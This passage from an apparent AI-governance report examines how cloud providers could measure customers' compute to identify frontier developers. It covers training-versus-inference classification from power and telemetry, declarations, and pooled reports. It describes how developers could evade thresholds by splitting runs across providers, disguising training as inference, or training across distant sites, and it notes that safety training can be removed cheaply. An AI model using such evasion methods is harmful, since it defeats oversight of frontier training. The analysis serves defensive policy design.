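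Real providers probably have many customers like B. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total, and names smaller language-model developers and inference as likely users of the rest. Egan and Heim had instead expected a list of the largest cloud customers to nearly match a list of frontier developers. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI guesses that their AI labs get only about half of that, because Google's cloud customers and both companies' other products also need much of it.

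### Whether inference should count

If the tier is meant to identify companies that can train frontier models, inference compute is irrelevant. Serving a finished model creates no new capability, and the provider that hosted the training already had a chance to check the developer.

Heim and colleagues give a reason to count inference. The compute behind a service reflects how many copies of the model are running and how fast each one works. If the model is capable enough to cause harm, more and faster copies could cause more of it, so a large deployment might need closer oversight. The US export rule of November 2026 also treats running advanced models as a concern.

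This argument depends on which model is running, and the provider usually can't see that. The size of an inference cluster is a much weaker indicator of how capable a model could be than the amount of compute in a training run, because 2,000 chips could serve either a frontier model or a popular translation tool.

The purpose also affects the choice of unit. For training, the total over time matters, so accelerator-hours weighted by chip performance are a reasonable unit once the provider has subtracted the hours spent serving users. For inference, the number of copies running at once matters more, so peak concurrent capacity is a better measure. A service that ran on B's 2,000 chips for one month would have a twelfth of B's accelerator-hours but just as many copies at any moment. Memory bandwidth would be a better weight than arithmetic speed, since it often limits how fast a model can answer.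 Estimated operations are the worst unit for inference. With the utilization figures assumed earlier, B's total is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and A's is 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, partly because B's chips spend much of their time waiting for data while serving users.

### How large developers divide their compute

The most detailed public breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference, so inference made up roughly a quarter of the total. About $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI owned very little compute at the time, so nearly all of this spending would have appeared in a cloud provider's accounts.

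The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and they include projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents spread the cost of research compute over several years without stating how many. Epoch AI assumed two. If it was three, inference would be 23% of the total instead of 26%. Epoch AI also presumes that the $1.8 billion leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. If so, Microsoft's records would show more inference on OpenAI's models than OpenAI's documents do.

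Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the estimate to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their R&D compute costs when they went public in January 2026. The last column of the table converts their results to accelerator-hours at $2 each, a typical H100 price at the time.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs in accelerator-hours |
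|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 240 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 16 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 13 million |

MiniMax's final training runs together took fewer hours than A's single run. Its total R&D compute comes to about 70 million hours, and Z.ai's to about 108 million. A threshold of 20 million hours would therefore catch both companies only if the provider counted all R&D compute, not just final training runs. MiniMax rents all of its R&D compute from cloud companies, so it is the kind of customer that providers would have to assign to a tier.

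These results also change the allowance a regulator should make for experiments. Egan and Heim put a developer's total compute at two to four times that of the final run. In the table it is 4 to 10 times. The gap is probably smaller in operations than in spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a long final run does. If final runs took 10% of the spending at 35% utilization, and everything else ran at 15%, final runs would account for about a fifth of the operations, and the total would be about five times the final runs.

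The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to guess the training compute of some models. One of these models, MiniMax's video generator, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute. Without it, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12%.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which makes inference 40% of the total. It calculated the inference figure from press reports that Anthropic kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers.

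Anthropic has since published far larger totals. Its filing to go public showed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The research company Sacra puts the third quarter alone at $9.863 billion, but cautions that the expense covers more than serving customers. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* reported an 85% margin from the same filing. If that is the margin on serving customers, and it held for the whole first half, serving them cost about $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. This would be a little over a quarter of the first half's compute expense, or more if the margin leaves out free users.

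Outsiders can't divide these totals among cloud companies. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the filing doesn't give Anthropic's payments to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through those companies' marketplaces, where they offer Claude to their cloud customers. Whether the chips used for those sales appear under Anthropic's account depends on contracts that Anthropic had not filed by early November.

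The older shares may also soon be out of date. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times what it spent in 2024.

For companies of this size, the split hardly affects the tier. At $2 per accelerator-hour, OpenAI's inference in 2024 would have come to about 900 million hours and its R&D to 2.5 billion. Either alone would have put it far above any threshold discussed so far. The split matters for customers with tens of millions of hours, such as B and MiniMax.

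### Seven uses of compute

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how they divide compute among seven uses. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. Mid-training continues with more selective data, and post-training shapes the model's behavior, often through reinforcement learning. The other uses are evaluation, experiments, external deployment and internal inference, which includes running the coding and research agents that the company's own staff use.

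Chan and colleagues want these figures to see how far AI has taken over AI research, which could show up as a growing share of compute for internal inference. They expect developers to know their total compute very precisely because they have to manage its cost. The main difficulty they identify is sorting that compute into categories, so they suggest one classifier that tags jobs when staff submit them to the cluster and another that tags the logs of internal agents and chats. Companies that organize their research differently might still not produce comparable figures.

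A cloud provider has a harder task because it doesn't see the job descriptions or the logs. Internal inference and external deployment can look the same to the provider, since both can run the same model on the same chips. To tell them apart, it would need to know who received the answers.

### What the provider can observe

A provider can try to identify the type of work from the power, network and chip readings it collects. The usual signs all have physical causes, but each has exceptions among ordinary workloads.

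A training run doesn't depend on user demand, so it uses its chips at a fairly constant rate day and night. Demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' waking hours, so DeepSeek could move chips to other work at night. But some customers run batch inference around the clock, sending millions of documents through a model. Agents that work overnight and users on several continents also flatten the load. Conversely, a research team that trains many small models may use the most compute during office hours.

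Power use distinguishes training from inference more clearly. The chips in a conventional training run all calculate at the same time and then all wait for the network. Waiting takes less power, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls once per step. Meta described swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. Chips that answer requests start and finish at different moments, so their swings mostly cancel out. But weather models and other large simulations can produce a rhythm similar to training, because they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Some training clusters barely show the rhythm because their operators smooth it to protect the electricity supply.

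Training also causes heavy traffic between servers, which combine their results after each step. Inference causes less, but a large model may not fit on one server. DeepSeek spread a single copy of its model over as many as 18 servers (144 chips), which exchanged data for every token. The provider can still look at how many servers exchange data with each other, because a conventional training run connects thousands of chips. Training jobs that fit on one server produce no traffic between servers.

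The volume of a cluster's outside traffic is a poor guide to whether it is running training or inference. At roughly four bytes per token, the 434 billion new input and output tokens that DeepSeek's service handled in a day come to about 1.7 terabytes. The 14.8 trillion tokens that trained DeepSeek-V3 come to about 59 terabytes, or 1.1 terabytes a day if the company had streamed them from elsewhere during the 54-day run. The pattern of traffic is more informative, because a service has many small exchanges with many users, while training data arrives in bulk. Even so, inference for a company's internal agents may send nothing outside the cluster, and training a model to browse the web will generate a great deal of outside traffic.

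Training also usually takes more memory per parameter, because the chip stores several extra numbers for each one, such as the proposed change and running averages of past changes. Inference needs only the parameters, but serving software tends to fill the remaining memory with data from users' conversations, so memory can look full in both cases. A better test is whether the parameters change, since training rewrites them constantly and inference only reads them. Heim and colleagues think this sign is hard to avoid, because a training run that didn't update the parameters in memory would be very slow, but they also think providers can't currently observe it.

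Counters for different number formats can separate scientific programs from AI, because most scientific programs use higher-precision numbers than AI does. The counters don't separate training from inference.

### Classification experiments

An early test of how well software can combine such signals used the 2022 MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains hardware readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data distinguished ten types of model architecture with 95% accuracy. This result doesn't establish that a provider can tell training from inference.

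They also doubt that the accuracy would carry over to a commercial data center. The researchers had mostly run the labeled jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider had to report customers to a regulator.

If 10,000 customers rent accelerators and 20 of them train frontier models, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would find 19 of the 20 but also flag about 500 of the others. If the provider first excluded everyone below a volume threshold, leaving 200 customers including all 20 frontier developers, it would wrongly flag only nine. Classification is therefore much more useful after the provider has measured volume.

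In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 with a probe that took 10 million readings a second. He made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. His classifier sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.955 as an unweighted average over the three classes. The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, when the program changes the model's parameters. A customer can falsify readings from software on the chip more easily than a measurement of the electricity going into it.

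The short recordings limit the method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which builds on this work, also divides its data into five-second windows. It labels a window as training only if the window contains at least one complete optimizer step, and it excludes windows with only part of a step from its detection rates. If a large model takes more than five seconds per step, no window would contain a complete step.

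A data center also mixes the signals of many jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a single meter covering one dominant training run, several smaller ones and some fine-tuning, and compares this with the same data center when inference replaces the dominant run. The smaller training runs produce similar but weaker patterns in the same frequency range, and the detector has to distinguish the main run from them. A cloud provider has an easier task than an inspector with one meter because it can read each server's power and knows which customer is using it.

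Software readings are easier to collect than 10 million measurements a second, but some slow the chip too much for normal use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes WAVE, an earlier method that identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy using 24 detailed chip counters. Collecting them made workloads take 13 to 54 times as long. The paper's own method uses readings that don't slow the chip down. Its data covers 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 without machine learning, in more than 1,400 records.

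In that set, 59 of the 93 training workloads imitate inference or work unrelated to machine learning. Gargiulo also recorded 680 examples of disguised training. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary jobs is only an upper limit on its accuracy on jobs from a customer who wants to mislead it. Accuracy can also fall without deception, because new training methods and chips change the patterns the classifier learned.

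Random classification errors of a few percent have little effect on measured volume. If a classifier mistook 5% of B's hours for training, B would appear to have about 0.9 million training hours, far below any threshold for frontier training. But errors are unlikely to be random. If a customer's software differs from the examples the classifier learned from, the classifier may make the same mistake every hour of the year, and the provider would then put nearly all of that customer's hours in the wrong category.

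### Work that is both

Reinforcement learning combines training with the inference that produces the answers the model learns from. Denain and Wu assume that it reaches lower utilization than pre-training because so much of it is inference.

Suppose A's 60-day run had been reinforcement learning, with 12,000 of its 16,000 chips producing answers and 4,000 updating the model. A classifier that labeled each chip correctly would count 17.3 million of A's hours as inference and only 5.8 million as training. A provider that subtracted the inference hours would rank A below E, although all 23.0 million hours went into making one model. The provider could avoid this by looking for inference chips that repeatedly receive new parameters from the same customer's training chips. An ordinary service also receives new versions of its model, but far less often.

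Synthetic data generation is harder to recognize. A developer can have an existing model write millions of examples and then train another model on them. Generating the examples is inference on every measure, with no parameter updates and little need for fast links. The European Union's method counts the generation toward the new model's training compute, and Denain and Wu class it as R&D.

A developer can also buy training examples generated by another company's model. Denain and Wu write that Anthropic has alleged MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. The compute that produced those answers would appear as Anthropic's inference for a customer, not in MiniMax's accelerator-hours.

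Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, causes the opposite problem. It includes optimizer updates, so a classifier should label it as training, but most fine-tuning jobs are tiny. A bank that fine-tuned a model on 64 chips for a week would use about 11,000 accelerator-hours. A company that fine-tuned models for thousands of clients could accumulate as many training hours as A without ever making a frontier model.

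A later training stage can also matter more than its share of compute would indicate. Epoch AI assumed that the additional training for OpenAI's o-series, the company's first models to reason at length before answering, took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. A developer that started from another developer's published model could therefore produce a much more capable one with relatively few compute hours.

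Evaluation and internal agents are inference, but they serve research. If a tier is meant to find frontier developers, the provider would do better to separate R&D from external deployment than training from inference. It would subtract only the hours that serve outside users, so synthetic data generation, reinforcement learning and a developer's own coding agents would stay in the total. This boundary depends on how the customer uses the outputs, which the provider can seldom determine from hardware readings.

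### Asking, looking up and proving

The provider can ask the customer what it uses the chips for. Heim and colleagues outline a process in which the provider first lists the few hardware configurations that could train a frontier model efficiently. It then runs or simulates typical jobs on each one to learn what readings they produce. Only customers who want those configurations have to state their intended use. The provider checks these statements against the readings and also follows up when the classifier is unsure.

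Declarations handle mixed work better than signals do, because a customer can say that its inference cluster produces training data. But a developer posing as B would submit the same declaration as B. The provider would also need to define the categories, since even published accounts don't use them consistently. Epoch AI combined OpenAI's "training" and "research" compute because it couldn't find out how the company distinguished them.

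*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares two classifiers for checking a customer's declared workload. One learns from labeled examples of training, inference and non-AI work. The other learns only what the declared work looks like and gives a high score to anything different. The second doesn't need examples of what a customer might be hiding, so it suits a provider that can't anticipate new training methods. An honest customer that updates its software might also get a high score, so the provider should treat a high score as a reason to ask the customer about the workload.

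For some customers, the bill shows whether they are training or using inference, so no classifier is needed. A customer that buys tokens is using inference, and one that submits jobs to a managed training service is training. The largest AI companies, however, tend to rent bare machines and run everything themselves, so their bills list only servers. The form of the contract helps a little, since Chan and colleagues note that pre-training requires months of planning and dedicated reservations. But B rents its chips for a full year, as many services do, so a long reservation doesn't prove that a customer is training.

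Hardware could eventually supply evidence that the customer can't easily fake. A processor with a trusted execution environment, the protected area used in confidential computing, can calculate a short fingerprint of the software loaded there and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The provider could check the signature and compare the fingerprint with a list of approved inference programs.

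Someone would first have to establish that an approved program can't train a model. Common AI software can run both training and inference, so the fingerprint would have to cover the customer's own code, and an auditor the customer trusted would have to read that code. A customer could also provide signed statements for only some of its chips. The provider could count every hour without a statement as training, which would give the customer a reason to cover its whole cluster.

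Even a perfect signature would prove only what the program did. B's chatbot and a developer's synthetic-data generator could run the same approved software and produce the same signature, so the provider would still need a declaration to tell them apart.

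## Compute outside one provider's records

A provider can count every accelerator-hour it sells to a customer and still miss most of the customer's compute, because the customer may also rent from other companies or run its own hardware. The customer's total is a sum:

Total compute = compute at this provider + compute at other providers + compute on the customer's own hardware

None of these amounts can be less than zero, so one provider's count of allocated hours is a lower bound on the total. The customer had at least that much and perhaps many times more. (Resellers are an exception, since their count includes compute that their own customers used.)

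Compute missing from a provider's records also limits what the provider can conclude from an upper estimate. The full-peak estimate for E rules out a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on this provider's chips alone, but not one that also used chips elsewhere. If E had an identical cluster at each of two other providers, the three clusters together could have reached 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

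### One developer's suppliers in 2026

Large developers routinely buy compute from several companies. Anthropic had to describe its contracts to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

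The table lists some of the suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums for the three big cloud companies, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the figures for SpaceX and for Anthropic's own data centers. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the AMD figure, which comes from a draft of the filing that Reuters saw. The Akamai figure is from DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*.

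| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing, 2026 to 2033 | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, 2026 to 2036 | At least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, 2026 to 2033 | At least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | Use of SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs, through 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |
| AMD | AI computing capacity | More than $20 billion expected |
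| Akamai | Servers for work on ordinary processors | $11.6 billion |
| Partners in "Anthropic Direct" | Dedicated data centers on five-year leases | $125.2 billion in rent |

Google's minimum is about 14% of the $895.4 billion. Even if Anthropic also buys the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute that it expects to need from 2028 to 2031, Google's share would be about a quarter. Dollars are a rough guide to compute, but at any plausible prices, none of these companies would see all of Anthropic's compute.

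Anthropic has ordinary commercial reasons for splitting its work among cloud companies. Forlini describes software that assigns this work to different chips at different companies, and Anthropic says the software took years to build. Splitting the work keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop rival models and could put their own needs first when compute is scarce.

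Compute from Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for its own data centers, is harder to measure from cloud bills. Anthropic (2025) announced custom-built sites in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a data center company. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the first facility under the plan began operating in 2026, and that Anthropic leases the chips directly and has other companies run the buildings. Dina's *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026) reports that the investment firms Macquarie and GIC will fund and own new US data centers that Anthropic rents.

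In such an arrangement, the landlord may know only the building, the leasing company the number of chips, and the operator the power and network traffic. None of them necessarily bills for accelerator-hours. A rule would have to define which of them is the compute provider, or require the developer to count its own use. Measuring volume on chips under a long lease poses the same problem as measuring it on chips the developer owns.

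Outsiders can't easily trace the compute that one provider's records miss. *How AI is powered* (2026), a study by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, places only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts at specific sites, out of the 15 gigawatts of computing capacity that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026.

The missing share would hardly change Anthropic's tier. Sean calculates that Microsoft's minimum, the smallest of the three cloud commitments, averages $6.7 billion a year. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, that would pay for about 2.4 billion H100-hours, roughly a hundred times customer A's total. The missing share matters much more for customers like E, whose whole project may exceed a threshold even though each piece falls below it.

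### How each unit responds

E looks half the size of A only because it rented half its chips elsewhere, without intending to hide them. The table assumes both halves ran on 8,000 H100s for 60 days, at 35% utilization and the same price.

| Unit | E at this provider | E's whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 11.5 million | 23.0 million |
| Estimated operations | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
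| Spend at $2.74 an hour | $32 million | $63 million |
| Peak capacity in total processing performance (TPP) | 127 million | 253 million |

With a threshold of 15 million accelerator-hours, both providers would put E in a lower tier, and neither would have made a mistake.

The share of spend missing from one provider's records can differ from the share missing in other units. If the second provider charged the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, E's other half would cost about $41 million, and the first provider's records would cover half the hours but only 44% of the spend. The missing share of estimated operations can also differ if the two providers assume different utilization figures for the same job.

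Peak capacity falls by half if a regulator counts the two sites separately, and the US rule of November 2026 combines only linked data centers. But if a customer uses its providers one after another, peak capacity is the only one of the four units that is not reduced in each provider's records. For example, if E had rented 16,000 H100s from one provider for 30 days and then 16,000 from another for 30 days, its hours, operations and spend at each provider would still be half of A's, but both providers would record a peak of 253 million TPP, the same as A's.

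### Splitting on purpose

A customer could also divide its compute to stay under a threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three ways a developer could do this. It could split a training run into consecutive stages under different accounts or providers, run parts of it in several places at the same time, or disguise it as another kind of work.

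This is expensive for several reasons, one of which is that capacity bought at short notice costs more. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "costs significantly more" than comparable compute on contracts of several years, and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program.

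If E had to pay 50% more for the second half of its chips, its bill would rise by a quarter, or about $16 million. A company that merely disliked paperwork would not pay that to avoid an identity check, but one that expected to fail the check might.

Capacity is also scarce. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available and still has more demand than it can serve. A developer that wanted several large clusters at once would have to find several providers with room, and waiting for them would delay its model. Honest customers also take chips wherever they can find them because of this scarcity, so using many providers is weak evidence of bad intent.

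The need to exchange data between parts of a training run restricts simultaneous work at distant sites, but not consecutive stages, because the developer has to move the partly trained model only once between stages. Seferis and Fist consider consecutive stages the most practical way to split a run because the job hardly changes. A provider that looked only at its own totals would be most vulnerable to this method.

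### Training across distant sites

Google trained Gemini Ultra at more than one location, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network between new data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta that lets them work on one job. These examples are good evidence that distance alone is no obstacle to training across sites. They are weaker evidence on whether a run can be hidden from providers, because a company that operates both sites and the connection between them has records of the whole job.

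The harder case is a run across unrelated sites with ordinary internet connections. Researchers cut communication about 500-fold in early experiments with DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's low-communication training method, and with an open version of it. According to Seferis and Fist, these experiments used only four servers with eight GPUs each and models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

Later runs were much larger. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on about 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers on three continents. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The Covenant-72B paper, published in March 2026, describes training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that participants connected over the internet. That is about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>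 operations. The paper reports that the model performed about as well as conventionally trained models with similar compute budgets.

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and about a two-hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> in the US state laws. Its training run used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1's, about 16 months earlier. If that pace continued, a run of this kind would reach the EU threshold in early 2028, though two projects by different groups are weak evidence of a trend. Both groups worked in public, so neither tested whether a provider would have noticed the training.

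Seferis and Fist think a provider would notice, because even a 1,000-fold cut would leave a frontier run with a large amount of traffic. Models of moderate size may be harder to notice. If a model with 70 billion parameters updated every ten seconds, each site would send about 1.2 petabytes (million gigabytes) a day. A 1,000-fold cut would reduce this to 1.2 terabytes, less than the 1.7 terabytes of text that DeepSeek's service handled in a day. A model ten times as large would send ten times as much, which would be easier to spot.

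Seferis and Fist also point out that the exchanges would come at regular intervals, and that a training run normally has no reason to send data outside its cluster. The regular timing is the better clue, because plenty of legitimate training now involves outside traffic, such as reinforcement learning with answers that chips at another site produce.

### Adding up related workloads

Seferis and Fist propose a way to find divided training runs. It depends on five assumptions:

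- Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to host frontier training.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network bandwidth and outside traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, using coded identifiers instead of names.
- A developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

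The last assumption sets the standard for success, which does not require making evasion impossible. Seferis and Fist count a developer that needs three years or more as "effectively safe", because the most advanced models would be well ahead by then.

The assumption about data rests on the 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, which Fist co-wrote. The assumption is reasonable for hardware and hours but weaker for bare-metal servers, where the customer controls the chip readings. The assumption about the number of companies is doubtful. Fewer than ten companies may be able to host a whole frontier run, but many more could host part of one, and reports from the largest ten would miss those parts.

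Seferis and Fist start by classifying each job. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or if it reaches all three thresholds, for theoretical operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. Otherwise, it counts as "potentially training" if it reaches one or two thresholds and as non-training if it reaches none.

One suggestion is to set the first threshold at 10<sup>24</sup> operations when the legal limit is 10<sup>26</sup>, so that the rule catches pieces of a larger run. The rate threshold should be low enough that training a frontier model at that rate would take three to four years. Performing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three years requires about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which is the 16-bit peak of about 1,070 H100s. The bandwidth threshold should match the fastest connections between GPUs.

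All five invented customers exceed the thresholds for operations and rate, so Customer B would count as training if its servers had fast enough links, and as potentially training otherwise, even though it trains nothing. A bank that fine-tuned a model for a week on 64 well-connected chips would also count as potentially training, solely because of its network.

Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed training run. They expect the burden to be tolerable because few companies can afford frontier training. But their thresholds also cover jobs far smaller than frontier training runs. A job of 10<sup>24</sup> theoretical operations takes about 281,000 H100-hours, which cost about $770,000 in October 2026, an amount many companies can afford.

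The method then takes all of a customer's suspicious jobs and looks for combinations that could belong together:

1. It adds the operations of consecutive jobs and divides the sum by their combined duration to get a rate.
2. It adds the operations of simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
3. It combines consecutive and simultaneous jobs that exchange more than that amount and adds those up too.

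If any total reaches the legal threshold in operations, or any rate reaches the rate threshold, an inspector reviews the customer. Seferis and Fist would set the data-transfer threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a 60-day run at full communication would send about 73 petabytes, so a 1,000-fold reduction gives a threshold of 73 terabytes. Copying DeepSeek-V3's training text from one cloud to another would transfer about 59 terabytes, so ordinary copying and backups could come close to the threshold.

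If the method were applied to E's two clusters, their combined total at full peak would be 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same as A's and still below 10<sup>26</sup>. The rate test would still flag E, because 8,000 H100s have more than seven times the threshold rate. Either provider could apply that test on its own.

Adding up a customer's compute across providers therefore matters mostly for customers that hold fewer than about 1,070 H100s at each provider. If the legal threshold were the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the number would be about 107. Much of the method's strength comes from setting a very low limit on speed, which requires many inspections. That limit is close to the November 2026 US threshold, which 760 H100s reach.

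The method also treats consecutive jobs crudely, adding them up without testing whether they are related. A customer that ran separate projects for long enough would eventually reach any threshold. C's cluster could pass 10<sup>26</sup> theoretical operations after 293 days, whatever workloads it ran.

Seferis and Fist make a better argument about disguise. Fake activity can only add to a job's compute, rate and bandwidth, so it cannot bring a real training run below the thresholds. The argument holds if the provider measures these quantities itself and the training method needs the usual bandwidth.

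Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions. They did not test the method on real or simulated customers, so they have no error rates. The method also fails without shared reports, since no single provider holds all the jobs. Seferis and Fist say reporting is only partly in place and expect the main difficulty to be political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate.

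Seferis and Fist name one failure case for their method, which is training whose parts work almost independently. For example, a developer could train several expert components separately and combine them into one model at the end, as researchers have done at small scale. The method would not add these jobs together because they would exchange almost no data, and many tiny jobs would be harder to find than a few large ones. They recommend that governments follow the research closely, and think that proofs from the hardware might become necessary.

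They would also revise the thresholds regularly to keep up with algorithms, which they estimate improve about threefold a year. The method does not cover removing the safety training from an openly published model, which takes little compute.

### Asking the customer

The simplest way to account for the missing share is to make customers declare the compute they have elsewhere. E would tell each provider about its other 8,000 H100s, and both would place it in the same tier as A. This requires no new authority and covers owned hardware as well as rented. The provider can't verify the answer, but a false one would give the government or the provider grounds to act later.

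Disclosing its total compute can seriously compromise a customer's confidentiality, because the provider may also be a competitor. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could learn about its compute requirements and use the knowledge in their own strategies. A customer could reveal much less by stating only whether its total is above the threshold, since the provider doesn't need the exact number to choose a tier.

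Declarations can also lead to double counting. If both of E's providers reported 23.0 million hours to a regulator, the regulator could add the two figures and get 46.1 million. Each provider should therefore report its own hours separately from the hours the customer declared.

Customers need a clear definition of what to declare. Global Data Center Hub found that the measures in Anthropic's filing overlap and cannot simply be added, which is one reason press reports gave different totals. Hours a customer has received are a safer basis than contracts, which may cover capacity that has not been built.

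Providers could limit their requests for information about compute used elsewhere to their larger customers. A customer that splits its compute among several suppliers must get at least an equal share from the largest one. If the threshold were 20 million hours, a provider could ask every customer that used at least 5 million. A customer that reached 20 million in total could then avoid the request only by using at least five suppliers. Owned hardware counts as a supplier here, but a developer that runs nearly everything on its own chips would still not be asked.

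### Pooling the reports

A regulator could instead collect each provider's count and add them up. Seferis and Fist assume this arrangement. It doesn't depend on the customer's honesty about other providers, and competitors don't see each other's figures. If providers swapped totals directly, they would learn how much business their rivals had won.

The regulator would hold a valuable collection of commercial secrets, and the legal objections to handing customer records to the US government would apply in full. Replacing customer names with codes would help only a little. Every provider would have to use the same code for the same customer, so somebody would have to keep a list matching codes to names. The largest customers would also be easy to guess, since few companies could rent 100,000 accelerators.

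Pooling works best if the reports list hours by type of chip. The regulator can then apply one set of performance weights to all of them, which it could not do with dollar totals or with operations that each provider estimated differently. Providers would have to mark resold hours to avoid double counting, and date each peak because a customer's peaks at two providers may fall in different months.

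Pooled reports also cover only the countries that collect them. Heim and colleagues think the success of provider oversight depends on several countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less scrutiny. Governments outside the United States would need reassurance about privacy before they joined. A pool that covered only US providers would be better than none, but its total would still be a lower bound on the customer's compute.

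### Tracing owned hardware

Records from E's cloud providers, even if pooled, would not include chips that E bought for itself. The chipmaker and its distributors have records of those sales, including the type, quantity and buyer. A regulator that collected these records could estimate how much hardware a developer owns without asking the developer.

Sale records measure capacity, not use. If E had bought its other 8,000 H100s, the records would imply a peak of 127 million TPP and up to 70 million accelerator-hours a year, but E's 60-day run used only 11.5 million of those hours. Sale records are therefore good for measuring peak capacity but can badly overstate compute volume in the other units.

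Chip sales records would also miss or misattribute many chips. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns, so a list of Nvidia's buyers would point to SpaceX. Leasing and secondhand sales cause the same problem. Google and Amazon can install chips of their own design in their own data centers without selling them.

Chipmakers already know what they sell, so the new exposure would be to the regulator. That exposure could still be serious, because a developer's purchases reveal its plans long before it releases a new model, and a leak could help competitors or affect share prices.

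Double counting is likely if the regulator adds sale records to cloud reports. If a cloud company bought 100,000 accelerators and rented 8,000 of them to E, the sale records would include all 100,000, and the cloud reports would count the same 8,000 again under E. The regulator could avoid this by using sale records only for chips that no provider reports.

Sale records are more useful for checking declarations than for building a total. If E declared 2,000 H100s of its own and the sale records listed 8,000, the regulator would have a specific discrepancy to ask about. E might have resold the other 6,000, leased them to another company or left them out of its declaration.

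## How the units rank the same customers

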